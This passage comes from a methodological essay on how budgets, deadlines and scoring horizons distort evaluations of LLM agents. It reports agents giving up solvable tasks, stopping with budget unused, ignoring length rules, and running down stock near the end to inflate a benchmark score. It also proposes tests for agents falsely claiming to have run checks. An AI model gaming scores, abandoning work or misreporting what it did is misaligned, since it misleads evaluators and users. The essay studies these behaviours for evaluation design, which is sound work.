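The instructions did not mention a token limit, so the models had to guess it, and some answers would indeed have exceeded it. The researchers estimated that a Claude model uses about 25 tokens per move, so a twelve-disk answer would take about 102,000 tokens, but they capped both Claude models at 64,000. Giving up was reasonable in those cases, but a ten-disk answer would take only about 26,000 tokens, well under the cap.

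The detector was also unreliable. When the researchers checked it against human labels for 50 pieces of reasoning, it wrongly flagged 21% of those without context anxiety and missed 20% of those with it. The human labellers agreed with one another only moderately. False positives could account for most of the lowest shares in the table, but the shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are too high to explain this way.

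On puzzles with the same number of disks, a given model's accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when its reasoning showed context anxiety. Its correct answers were also 54% longer on average. These are correlations, and context anxiety might appear because an attempt is already going badly.

To test whether training could remove the behaviour, Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that showed no context anxiety. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. On five-disk puzzles, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. The choice of examples mattered, since a control model trained on all correct solutions, including the anxious ones, scored only 46.7%.

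The gain in accuracy was smaller than the fall in anxiety. With 30 puzzles at each level, it was only two more correct answers. On seven-disk puzzles, detected anxiety fell from 63% to 34%, but the model still failed 28 of the 30, so most of those failures must have had a cause other than anxiety.

### Agents that expect to finish too soon

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite error. They recorded five models working without a budget, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every turn how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required searching for documents, repairs to real software, and managing a simulated warehouse. In the warehouse task, the models estimated money, time and storage space instead of tokens.

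In all 20 combinations of model and task, the predicted ranges were too low more often than too high. Models that completed more tasks did not necessarily make better predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most software repairs, at 72%, but only 30% of its ranges for successful runs contained the true figure. GPT-5.2 Instant completed 58% and had the best ranges, but only 44% of them contained the true figure.

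The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They did not often change this assessment until the final fifth of the run.

Even so, Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping each run when the model first called it impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. Overall success would fall by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This could be a sensible way to cut costs in deployment, but in a test, the agent's score would then depend on how readily it predicts failure as well as on its ability. The calculation relies on replayed runs, so it doesn't show how the models would behave if they had to make forecasts while working.

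### Three different estimates

These findings are easier to reconcile once it is clear what each model had to estimate.

| Evidence | What the model estimated | When | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition's work on Devin | Tokens left in the window | While working | Too low |
| Igbinedion and colleagues | Tokens in an answer it had already written | Afterwards | 24% too high with context anxiety, 19% too low without |
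| Lin and colleagues | Tokens or other resources still needed | At each turn of a replayed run | Too low |

An agent could underestimate either its remaining budget or what the task needs, and the two errors have opposite effects on its behaviour. Suppose it has 50,000 tokens left and needs 40,000 to finish. If it thinks only 30,000 are left, it may rush or give up. If it knows it has 50,000 but thinks it needs only 20,000, it may use 30,000 on an extra feature and run out before the main job is done.

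Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how long an answer will be. Their measurement supports this only weakly, because it tests whether a model can count the tokens in a finished answer, not whether it can forecast them. The error is also too small to explain why models give up. With a 24% overestimate, a ten-disk answer of 26,000 tokens would seem to take about 32,000, still only half of the Claude models' limit. A model that gave up must also have assumed a much lower limit, or been reluctant to write out a thousand moves for some other reason.

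### Stopping with most of the budget left

Some agents stop early even when they can check exactly what they have left. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 that each tried to answer the main question of an unpublished research paper. Each had five days, which the researchers later extended to six, along with $3,000 for model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents could check their spending and remaining time whenever they wanted.

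Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although their own automated reviewer was still rejecting their papers. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learn from human writing. The agents may also have run out of useful ideas. At the original deadline, they listed in their reports what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them another 24 hours. One agent used nine of those hours on a new experiment, which failed. The scientists who wrote the original papers still rejected both of the agents' papers.

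A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem, as the agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. But this version of the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so it could not finish early. Because the model and the software both changed, the comparison cannot show which caused the difference.

Other evaluators have also had to prompt agents to continue. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can improve small language models within a fixed time. According to a note on its leaderboard, quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, someone manually told GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. This is a reasonable way to find out what an agent can achieve, but the final score is a poor guide to what a user would get by leaving the agent alone, so evaluators should also record the score at the first voluntary stop.

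### Compacting too early

An agent that manages its own context can also compact it too soon, summarising its record while it still has plenty of space. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, NVIDIA, November 2026) measured when four models first compacted their context. The models could see how full it was, and in one version they were also told to consider compacting only when it was 85% full. The table shows how full the context typically was at the first compaction.

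| Model | Context limit | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 tokens | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 tokens | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 tokens | Almost never compacted | 16% |

Without the instruction, Kimi K3 typically began replacing its record with summaries after using only about 37,000 of its 128,000 tokens. Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi's developers penalised very long runs in training, which may have taught it to save tokens even when it didn't need to. The fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was less sensitive to the instruction.

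Early compaction can lose information. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 percentage points lower without the instruction than when the software compacted for them. The test had 90 questions about government finances, so the gap is about seven questions. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss.

A warning that the context is nearly full can also lead a model to end a run that could have continued. When models received this warning under a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer, while the other three mostly compacted their context. An evaluator might read Opus 5.5's response as a lack of persistence, when the model could have taken the warning as a request to finish.

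Clearer instructions may help prevent an agent from stopping early. Anthropic says that Claude may wrap up its work near the context limit, and suggests telling it that the software will compact the context automatically and that it should not stop early to save tokens. The evaluator should say this only if it is true, because an agent that relies on compaction that doesn't happen will fill its window and stop mid-task.

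### Testing whether deadlines lead to broken rules

A deadline might also lead an agent to skip safety checks, break rules or claim to have done work it hasn't. The shortcuts Cognition described are a reason to take this seriously. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their case studies, but the agents did ignore rules about the length of their papers and the time to spend exploring. The researchers attribute this to instructions having less influence on the agents over a long run. Every agent had a deadline, so the case studies can't show whether the deadline contributed.

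A controlled test would change only the stated deadline. For example, an evaluator could ask agents to repair a program and require them to run a ten-minute set of checks before submitting. The evaluator would tell some agents that they have 30 minutes and others that they have three hours, while the software allows everyone three hours. A third group would get messages of the same length about the time used so far, with no deadline, to show whether the interruptions alone change the agents' behaviour.

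The evaluator should record whether each agent ran the checks and, separately, whether it said that it had. A false report is stronger evidence of misconduct than a missing check, because an agent with two minutes left can't complete ten minutes of checks but can still admit to skipping them. The evaluator would need about 200 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false reports from 10% to 20%.

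### Deciding what to tell the agent

Disclosing a budget lets the agent plan its work and leave time to submit it, rather than guess at the limit as the Tower of Hanoi models did. But a stated budget can also cause failures. Anthropic's *Task budgets* warns that Claude may refuse a job, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small. An evaluator who sees unexpected refusals should therefore try a larger budget before concluding that the agent lacks the ability.

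A countdown helps agents that can't keep track of their remaining budget by themselves, as it did in the negotiation experiment by Sehgal and colleagues. But each update also reminds the agent of the end and lets it time its behaviour precisely. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent works without a deadline should leave the countdown out.

A countdown can also be wrong. Anthropic's software automatically subtracts everything still in the conversation from the budget. Suppose an agent has used 45,000 of 100,000 tokens, and the developer resends the full conversation with the budget reduced to 55,000. The software may subtract the same 45,000 again and show the model that only about 10,000 remain. The model's behaviour would then look like context anxiety, although it would be a sensible response to an incorrect number.

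Extensions show whether an unfinished agent could have used more time. They are less useful for showing how it would have behaved with a longer budget from the start, because it may already have abandoned its more ambitious plans. They can also favour some agents if the evaluator grants them case by case. It is fairer to set a rule in advance, such as one extension of 20% for every agent that reaches the limit, and not to tell the agents about it.

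The safest default is to test the agent with the same limits and messages it will meet in deployment. If users will give it a two-hour deadline, the evaluator needs to see how it behaves under that deadline. If deployment has no fixed end, the evaluator still has to stop the test somewhere, and Cognition's method of providing more room than the test will use can keep that stop from influencing the agent. But the agent then won't prepare for the stop, so more runs will end with unfinished work, which the evaluator has to treat as missing data.

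### A sample protocol

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a coding agent that will work in deployment with a million-token window, automatic compaction and no stated budget.

1. List every limit on the run and read the complete text that the model receives. The provider's software may add token counts that the evaluator never wrote.
2. Run a pilot with no stated budget and a very high cap, and record how many tokens each task uses. Anthropic recommends starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that covers 99 tasks in 100. If that is 180,000 tokens, the evaluator could try a stated budget of 200,000 and a hard cap of 400,000.
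3. Run every task under each of the four conditions in the table below, with the same hard cap and the same accurate description of compaction. Word the budget as a target, so that the agent does not receive a false statement about when the run will stop.
4. At fixed points, question a copy of the agent, as in the repeated games with a hidden end. Ask it how many tokens are left, how many the task still needs and whether it expects to succeed.
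5. Record why each run stopped, how much budget was left, when the agent first compacted, and which checks it carried out.
6. If an agent stops early, save its work and score it. Then send a fixed message asking it to continue, up to three times, and score the final result separately.

| Condition | What the agent hears about its budget | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | Nothing | 400,000 tokens |
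| Low total | Aim to finish within 200,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |
| Low countdown | The same target, with the tokens left at each turn | 400,000 tokens |
| High countdown | Aim to finish within 400,000 tokens, with the tokens left at each turn | 400,000 tokens |

The two countdown conditions differ only in the number the agent sees. If agents with the low countdown run fewer checks or give up more often in their first 200,000 tokens, the stated budget is the likely cause. The evaluator should leave later behaviour out of this comparison, because an agent that passes its target and keeps running has learned that nobody enforces the target. Comparing the low total with the low countdown shows the effect of the updates.

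The no-budget condition is closest to deployment, so its results should count most in predicting how the agent will work for users. If agents in this condition still stop early or compact at 30% of their window, removing the stated budget has not fixed the problem. The copies' answers can then help show whether the agents imagine a limit, misjudge the remaining work, or think they have finished.

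## Valuing what is left when the run stops

When a run stops, an agent may still hold unsold stock, unpaid invoices or a half-finished project. The evaluator has to decide how much these add to the score. That amount is the terminal value in backward induction, so an agent that knows the scoring rule should start adjusting to it before the last step.

Simulated businesses show this clearly because everything in them has a price. Several recent tests have a language model run a company for a year or more of simulated time. When the run stops, the same full warehouse can be worth nothing, a fraction of its cost or its full cost, depending on the rule for valuing leftover stock.

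### One unit of stock under three scoring rules

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which eight companies compete for the same customers over 500 days. Each company sells the same three products, and its agent can change prices, stock levels and investments every seven days. A company buys the mid-tier product for 48 and initially sells it for 75. A unit still unsold on day 500 adds 15 to the score. This is its liquidation value, an estimate of what it would fetch in a quick sale.

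Suppose the agent thinks that one more unit has a probability *p* of selling before the end. Ignoring storage costs, buying it pays on average if

$$75p + 15(1-p) > 48$$

This requires *p* to be above 0.55. If only cash counts, an unsold unit adds nothing and the threshold rises to 48/75, or 0.64. If unsold stock counts at cost, the agent ends up with either 75 or 48, so it gains on average however small the chance of a sale. For a price *P*, a cost *c* and a terminal value *v* below the cost, the threshold is

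$$p > \frac{c-v}{P-v}$$

The rule also determines how much the agent should buy. In the table, customers are assumed to be equally likely to want any number of units from 0 to 100 before the end.

| What an unsold unit adds to the score | Chance of sale needed | Units to buy | Lowest price worth accepting on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 36 | Anything above 0 |
| Liquidation value | 55% | 45 | Just above 15 |
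| Cost | Anything above 0% | 100 | Just above 48 |

If the company kept trading, each unsold unit would save the agent from buying another for 48 later. Storage costs only 0.03 a day, so a unit that waits 100 days for a buyer is still worth about 45. Counting stock at cost therefore comes closest to its value in a continuing business, provided the stock would sell within a reasonable time. It greatly overvalues the stock of a company with ten years' supply in its warehouse.

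### Running down the stock in CEO Arena

The score in CEO Arena is

$$S = C + \sum_j v_j\,(H_j + I_j) - W$$

Here *C* is the company's final cash, and *W* is its starting value of 516,000 dollars. For each product *j*, $H_j$ is the number of units in the warehouse, $I_j$ the number paid for but not yet delivered, and $v_j$ the liquidation value.

Production capacity, product knowledge and unfinished projects add nothing to the final score. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this gives agents "a genuine incentive to avoid late investments". The largest research project costs $75,000 and takes a median of 150 days, so one begun after day 350 would probably finish too late to raise the score. Knowledge fades so slowly that about 80% of it remains after 500 days. A company that kept investing until the end would therefore have better products for years afterwards, but its score would include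 only the cost of those late investments.

The instructions told the agents that projects, knowledge and capacity had no terminal value, and advised them to compare an investment's payback time with the days remaining. So if an agent stops investing near the end, that is weak evidence that it would have foreseen the problem without help.

In one run, GPT-6 Astra decided on day 490 to set all its reorder targets to zero from day 491. Over the last ten days it bought no stock, sold goods for $39,775 and paid $5,840 in other costs, so its cash rose by about $33,900. At the usual profit margins, replacing the goods it sold would have cost roughly $25,000. About three-quarters of the rise in cash therefore came from not restocking.

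The company finished with 53 units and none on order. Even a company with the smallest capacity can ship 60 units a day, and new stock takes at least five days to arrive. Anyone who took over on day 501 would soon have had nothing to sell, but none of this lowered Astra's score.

Yan and colleagues chose this run as an illustration after seeing the outcomes, so it does not show how common such behaviour was. Over 24 runs, Astra's leftover stock had an average liquidation value of $1,090. Rule CEO, a simple program that restocks to the same level whatever the date, finished with about $4,000 of stock. The difference could mean that Astra usually sold off its stock near the end, or that it kept less stock throughout.

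To check how much the valuation mattered, Yan and colleagues removed the value of leftover stock from all 216 company results. The ranking of Rule CEO and the eight language models stayed the same. Stock had added between $1,100 and $15,900 to the average scores, which ranged from a gain of $117,000 to a loss of $435,000. DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly fell behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, as its lead shrank from about $5,300 to $600. Counting stock at cost would roughly triple its value and also leave the ranking unchanged.

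As Yan and colleagues point out, rescoring does not change the recorded decisions. Astra had little reason to hold stock that would count for less than a third of its cost. It might have kept ordering under a rule that counted stock at cost. Rescoring can correct a cutoff artefact, but only new runs under a different rule can show how the rule affects behaviour.

The valuation can also account for most of an individual result even when it hardly affects the averages. On day 105 of one run, Doubao Seed 1.8 raised its reorder targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The next day's purchases and other activity reduced its cash from $467,095 to $57, and it went bankrupt on day 110, less than a dollar overdrawn. Its score still included $151,610 for the stock in its warehouse. The agent could not have used that value to save the company because it had no way to sell stock at the liquidation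 price.

This run was part of a test of how agents affect their rivals. Yan and colleagues ran the market once with DeepSeek V4 Pro and once with Rule CEO in its place, and Doubao scored $151,190 lower when DeepSeek was present. Leftover stock accounted for $150,810 of that gap. Doubao went bankrupt in both runs, but with DeepSeek present it lasted until day 304 and had far less stock left.

### A company with cash and no customers

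*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) applies a stricter rule by scoring the agent only on the cash it holds on day 500. The agent runs a company that sells software subscriptions, starting with $1 million and no customers. Customers who would have kept paying for years add nothing to the score beyond what they have paid by that day.

Claude Fable 5 kept customers into the last week of its best run and finished with $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420 of its best run and finished with $11.3 million. (Its other two runs ended in bankruptcy at around day 190.) A buyer would probably value the two companies more than $1.3 million apart, because Claude Fable 5's still had paying customers.

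Sol's loss of customers looks like an end effect, but Chen and colleagues do not show that the horizon caused it, and the timing fits poorly. Customers pay every 30 days, so an agent preparing for the end should at some point stop paying to attract new ones but keep collecting from existing ones for as long as they bring in more than they cost. Sol had no customers for the last 80 days, so it missed two or three rounds of payments.

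Competitors in the simulation keep raising customers' expectations, so Sol may have found its customers too expensive to keep, or tried to keep them and failed. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers in its best run, but it lost them around the middle, when the end was probably too far away to be the reason. Running Sol again with 700 days would be a better test. If the horizon caused the loss, Sol should keep its customers for longer.

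Fable 5 left clearer evidence that it was planning for the end. On day 469, it wrote a program to forecast its final cash under different rates of customer loss. It assumed that weekly spending on operations, which includes customer support, would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the final week. Cutting support saves money immediately, while many of the resulting cancellations would come after day 500. Fable 5 may also have planned part of the cut because it expected to have fewer customers.

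Chen and colleagues also tested a 50-day version and told the models about the shorter horizon. No model finished with more than its starting cash, which they interpret as weakness even at short-term goals. But 50 days leave little time to recover an investment. Fable 5's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 of its best 500-day run before it began to grow. A model might do badly in the short version because it invests as if it had 500 days, or because it plans for 50 days but carries out the plan poorly. We can't tell which from final cash alone, but comparing how much the models spent in the first 50 days of each version would help.

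### What other benchmarks count

Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna (2026), in *Factory-simulator*, compare the rules of several business simulations and conclude that the simulations' financial scores are not directly interchangeable. The table adds CEO Arena, CEO-Bench and two others to their list.

| Benchmark | What counts at the end |
|---|---|
| OR-Gym (inventory task) | Rewards during the run, with no value for leftover stock |
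| InventoryBench | Profit margins on sales, minus storage costs |
| Vending-Bench | Net worth, with stock at wholesale value |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Money balance |
| CEO-Bench | Cash |
| CEO Arena | Cash, plus stock at liquidation value |
| Factory-simulator | Cash, money owed by customers, and stock at salvage value |
| E-Commerce Bench | Total assets |

Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine business, changed its scoring rule between versions. Epoch AI reports that the main score in Vending-Bench 2 is the money balance at the end of a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Buying stock at the wholesale price on the last day would leave the score unchanged under the original rule, but lowers it by the full purchase price under the new one. A model that restocks as usual until the end could therefore look worse in the second version even if its behaviour is the same.

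A scoring rule can also value leftover stock implicitly. InventoryBench has no separate term for stock left at the end, but if the profit margin deducts a unit's cost only when the unit sells, the agent never pays for unsold units. This has the same effect as valuing them at cost.

Money that customers still owe can matter more than stock. In one of Wodecki and colleagues' examples, a factory delays an assembly job by one period, so it pays a late penalty of 8 and the customer's payment of 200 arrives after the run ends. Final cash falls by 208, although the factory is only 8 worse off. In a longer test, a team of language-model agents finished with a profit of 203,627, but counting only cash would have shown a loss, because customers still owed the team 211,964 and its cash balance was −15,503.

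*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes running a business as a continuing task with no final state, but still has to score it after 365 days. Its simulated marketplace holds the money from each sale for nine days after shipping, and the agent must then withdraw it. In the paper's example, an order for 40 units costs ¥2,447 and brings in its first cash on day 16. If the score were the bank balance alone, a similar order in the last two weeks would look like a pure loss.

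### Four remedies and how agents could exploit them

The simplest remedy is to count leftover assets at their liquidation value. This is hard to exploit if the value is well below cost, but the agent then still has a reason to run down its stock. If the value exceeds the purchase price, for instance because a supplier offers a discount, the agent can raise its score by filling the warehouse on the last day. A fixed value per unit also doesn't account for how hard it would be to sell 10,000 units at once. The evaluator can value each additional unit at less than the one before, or count only as much stock as the company could sell in a month.

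Valuing leftover stock at close to its replacement cost causes a different problem, because the agent becomes nearly indifferent to how much it buys. One of Wodecki and colleagues' comparison planning programs values leftover stock at 1.01 times replacement cost. In one situation, lowering the multiplier to 1.00 changed the program's preferred purchase from 176 units to 32, although the two plans differed in value by less than one unit of money under either setting. An evaluator who saw only the purchases might think the program's strategy had changed completely.

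Another option is going-concern value, which is what the company would be worth to someone who intended to keep running it. This can include the value of its customers, reputation and unfinished projects. A common shortcut is to multiply recent profit. But if the company is valued at 24 times its profit in the final month, cutting $1,000 of customer support that month adds $1,000 to its cash and $24,000 to its valuation. This could make the end effect worse than if only cash counted.

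Using the average monthly profit over the last year would reduce the $24,000 to $2,000. Valuing each customer instead would encourage the agent to attract people with large discounts, even if they would leave when the discounts ended. In a simulation, the evaluator can use records that the agent cannot see, such as how satisfied each customer really is. A valuation based on those records is harder to inflate with short-lived tricks.

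The evaluator can also score the company before the run stops, for example on day 440 of 500. The agent must not know the scoring date, or that date becomes the new end. The evaluator should not give it a false date, but can say that the date is secret. An agent that guesses the date, or learns it from repeated tests, can still prepare for it.

To remove the end effect, the run must continue after the scoring date for longer than the slowest investment takes to pay off. In CEO Arena, scoring on day 490 would have come before Astra stopped restocking, but months too late to remove the effect on large research projects. Even an early enough scoring date can leave a cutoff artefact, because the evaluator still has to value the stock held on that date. If stock were valued at 15 per unit, a company with normal stock would score worse than one that happened to have run low.

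The most thorough remedy is to have a fixed program take over from the agent. The agent runs the company until day 500, the program runs it until day 700, and the score is the cash on day 700. This gives the agent a reason to leave behind stock, good products and satisfied customers. In CEO Arena, Rule CEO could be that program. It makes no language-model calls, so the extra days would take little compute, and it ignores how much time is left, so it would not run down the company before day 700.

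But an agent that knows its successor can prepare the company for that program. Rule CEO never changes capacity or bids for large contracts, so the agent would gain little by leaving a company that was ready to expand. It could also take shortcuts that harm the company after day 700. Choosing the successor at random from several different programs would reduce the first problem, and running the company for longer would help with the second.

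If running a successor isn't practical, the evaluator can publish separate figures for each company's cash, stock, debts, money owed by customers and number of customers. Readers can then assign their own values to these and check whether the ranking changes. The evaluator should still tell the agents before the run which rule will determine their score.

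## Measuring the end effect and correcting for it

A good scoring rule can reduce an end effect, but the evaluator still has to measure what remains. The first step is to make two plots of the agent's behaviour, one against steps since the start and one against steps remaining. As in the simulated shop with two deadlines, a change caused by elapsed time should begin at the same point in the first plot for runs of any length, while a change caused by the end should begin at about the same point in the second.

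If all the runs have the same length, the two plots differ only in their axis labels. Step 91 of a 100-step run is always the tenth step from the end, so the data can't show whether distance from the start or distance from the end matters.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran into this problem in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. At each of 20 steps, a language-model agent could claim a reward of 1 and leave, or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Among agents that gave up waiting in the last six steps, 19.7% gave fatigue or boredom as their reason, compared with 10.6% over the whole run. They may have done so because they had waited a long time or because they were near the end of the run. Adding 40-step runs would help separate the two explanations.

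Both plots should also use the same set of runs throughout. If half the runs stop by step 50, the later averages cover only the other half, and a change may simply reflect which runs are left.

A common shortcut is to compare only the last two rounds. Affonso defines the end effect in ten-round games as cooperation in round 10 minus cooperation in round 9. This measure detects a sudden change in the last round but misses one that comes earlier. If cooperation fell from 90% to 20% in round 8 and stayed there, the measured effect would be zero.

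Affonso's categories can also hide an end effect. A model counts as a strategic exploiter if it cooperates in more than 50% of games in round 9 and fewer than 10% in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 30.4% to zero, but it didn't qualify because its round 9 rate was below the 50% threshold.

### Designs that separate the causes

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
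|---|---|---|
| Several known lengths | Whether a change moves with the end or stays at the same step | Agents expecting a longer run may plan differently from the start |
| One length, disclosed to only some agents | The effect of knowing the length | The other agents may guess when the run will end |
| An announced end, then an unannounced continuation | Whether behaviour recovers after the end has passed, and what late shortcuts cost | Agents may expect another end soon, or stop believing their instructions |

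For the second design, the evaluator can withhold the length without saying anything false. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the software ends each game after at most ten periods, but the agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown. The evaluator should compare the two groups at every step, because knowing the length can affect the whole run, as it did for the largest model in Teo's experiment.

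Economists have long used the third design. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) gave people 50 tokens per round for ten rounds. Players earned one cent for each token they kept, while each token they put into a shared fund paid half a cent to each of the five group members. Players in fixed groups contributed 24.1 tokens on average in round 1 and 5.8 in round 10.

In some sessions, Andreoni then announced another ten rounds. The average contribution in fixed groups returned to within 0.2 tokens of its first-round level, and six of the 15 players contributed exactly what they had in round 1. If contributions had fallen only because players gradually learned that keeping tokens paid better, a restart should not have reversed the fall. Players whose groups changed every round reacted less. Their average contribution rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but had fallen to 5.3 two rounds later. Andreoni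 and Croson report that a second experiment, by Croson, also showed a larger restart effect in fixed groups.

A restart removes the end but also gives players a fresh beginning, and either could change their behaviour. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the end should let the run continue with as little announcement as possible.

### What it costs to mislead the agent

Andreoni told the players that they had finished early and had just enough time for ten more rounds, so that they would not expect a second restart. He then stopped after three rounds because of his budget. He advises against such deception when there is an alternative, since players who discover it have reason to doubt later instructions, including those in other researchers' experiments.

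A language model with no memory between runs can't use what it learned in one run, such as that the stated end was false, in the next. But transcripts of the test may end up in the training data of later models, which could learn that a stated end is often false. An evaluator would then measure a smaller end effect in those models than they would show with a real deadline.

Once an agent that expected 100 steps reaches step 101, it knows its instructions were wrong. If it breaks more rules from then on, it may have concluded that nobody enforces them.

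The evaluator can avoid most of this with a true statement, such as "your score covers the first 100 steps", which leaves open whether the run will continue. This method tests how the agent behaves at the end of a scored period, so it cannot replace a test in which the agent expects to be switched off. An agent that remembers earlier runs will be surprised only the first time a run continues.

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tried an unannounced continuation with language-model agents. Each agent had five million tokens and ten hours to process millions of items using few tokens per item, for instance by training a small model to do it. The software stopped 21 of the 60 runs when their tokens ran out. The researchers repeated those 21 with the same stated budget but did not enforce it.

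Some scores rose sharply. Claude Opus 5's average for detecting AI-written text went from 0.713 to 0.929, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT 5.6 Sol's average for extracting product details went from 0.184 to 0.386. But the researchers repeated only the runs that had hit the cap, and they started those again from the beginning. Bad luck probably contributed to some of the original failures, so the repeats might have scored higher even with the cap in force. Saving each run at the cap and continuing from that point would avoid this problem.

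### The two-length estimate

Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent breaks a rule in 2% of steps, but in 10% of the last ten. A 100-step run has 90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 2.8 violations on average, and a 200-step run has 4.8. The average rates are therefore 2.8% and 2.4%, and both are above the 2% that applies away from the end. Dividing the extra violations by the extra steps recovers it:

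$$\frac{200 \times 2.4\% - 100 \times 2.8\%}{200 - 100} = \frac{4.8 - 2.8}{100} = 2.0\%$$

This works because the average total for a run of *T* steps is α*T* + β, where α is the steady rate and β is the fixed number of extra violations each run adds, in this case 0.8. Subtracting one total from the other cancels β.

Statisticians use the same idea to handle the unusual first part of a simulation. Glynn's *A Low Bias Steady-State Estimator for Equilibrium Processes* shows that the expected running total of many random processes approaches a straight line of this form, and uses the result to reduce the bias of the ordinary average. For an end effect, β is fixed if the effect covers the same number of final steps in runs of any length, as it does in tasks with the turnpike property.

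The table gives the average number of violations for four versions of the invented agent.

| Behaviour | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | Estimate from 100 and 200 | Estimate from 200 and 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, but 10% in the last ten steps | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The same, but also 6% in the first 20 steps | 3.6 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| As in the first row, plus a rise of 0.01 percentage points per step | 3.3 | 6.8 | 16.8 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
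| 2%, but 10% in the last tenth of the run | 2.8 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In the second row, a fixed start-up effect adds 0.8 violations to every run. This cancels too, so the estimate stays at 2.0%. But β is now 1.6, and we cannot tell from the totals alone how much of it comes from the start and how much from the end.

If the agent's underlying rate drifts slowly, there is no steady rate to estimate. The 3.5% estimate is the average underlying rate over steps 101 to 200, and by step 1,000 the rate would be 12%. Adding a third episode length reveals the problem because it gives a second estimate that disagrees with the first.

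The last row is more likely to mislead. The end effect grows in proportion to the length of the run, so both pairs of lengths give the same estimate, 2.8%, which looks reliable even though it is wrong. Only the plot by steps before the end shows the error, because the raised rate covers ten steps in the shortest runs and 40 in the longest.

If the evaluator has records of each step, they can make a better comparison by setting the 100-step runs against the first 100 steps of the 200-step runs. Both groups of agents have been running for the same time, but only those in the 100-step runs are near the end. The difference, 0.8 violations in every row of the table, is the end effect in a 100-step run. The comparison fails only if the end of the longer run already affects its first half, or if agents behave differently at the start when they expect a longer run.

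*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also works from shortened records, but uses them to estimate the success rate at many token budgets from runs with a high cap. On the Intercode security tasks, one model succeeded more than half the time within 125,000 tokens. This shows the effect of stopping the record early, but not how the model would act if it were told it had only 125,000 tokens. New runs with that stated budget would show both effects together, and subtracting the success rate in the shortened records from the rate in the new runs would leave the end effect.

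### How many runs to collect

Suppose the steps in the invented example are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra 0.8 violations at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 57 runs of each length when comparing all of the first 100 steps. Comparing only steps 91 to 100 removes most of the noise and reduces the number to about 14, provided the evaluator chose those steps in advance.

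The two-length estimate needs far more data than dropping the last steps of each run. With 100 runs of each length, its standard error is 0.27 percentage points, which is large for a rate of 2%. Using the same total number of steps for 200-step runs and dropping the last ten steps of each gives a standard error of 0.08 percentage points. The two-length estimate is therefore most useful when the evaluator has only run totals or does not know how many steps to drop.

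With few runs, correcting the bias can make the estimate less accurate. Awad and Glynn (2007), in *On the Theoretical Comparison of Low-Bias Steady-State Estimators*, argue for comparing such methods on mean square error, which combines bias with random variation. With ten runs of each length, the two-length estimate has a typical error of 0.85 percentage points. The plain average of fifteen 200-step runs, which take the same total number of steps, has a typical error of 0.49, even though it is biased upwards by 0.4. With 100 runs of each length, the two-length estimate is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.27 against 0.41 for a plain average using the same number of steps.

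Real steps are not independent, because one mistake often leads to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. In another test, when one command departed from the usual sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

If any two steps in a run have a correlation of ρ, a run of *m* steps inflates the variance of the average by a factor of

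$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For 100 steps per run and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is almost 6. A hundred such runs contain 10,000 steps but only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. The evaluator should therefore calculate one figure per run, measure its spread in a pilot of perhaps 20 runs, and use that spread to work out the number of runs needed.

### Choosing the cut in advance

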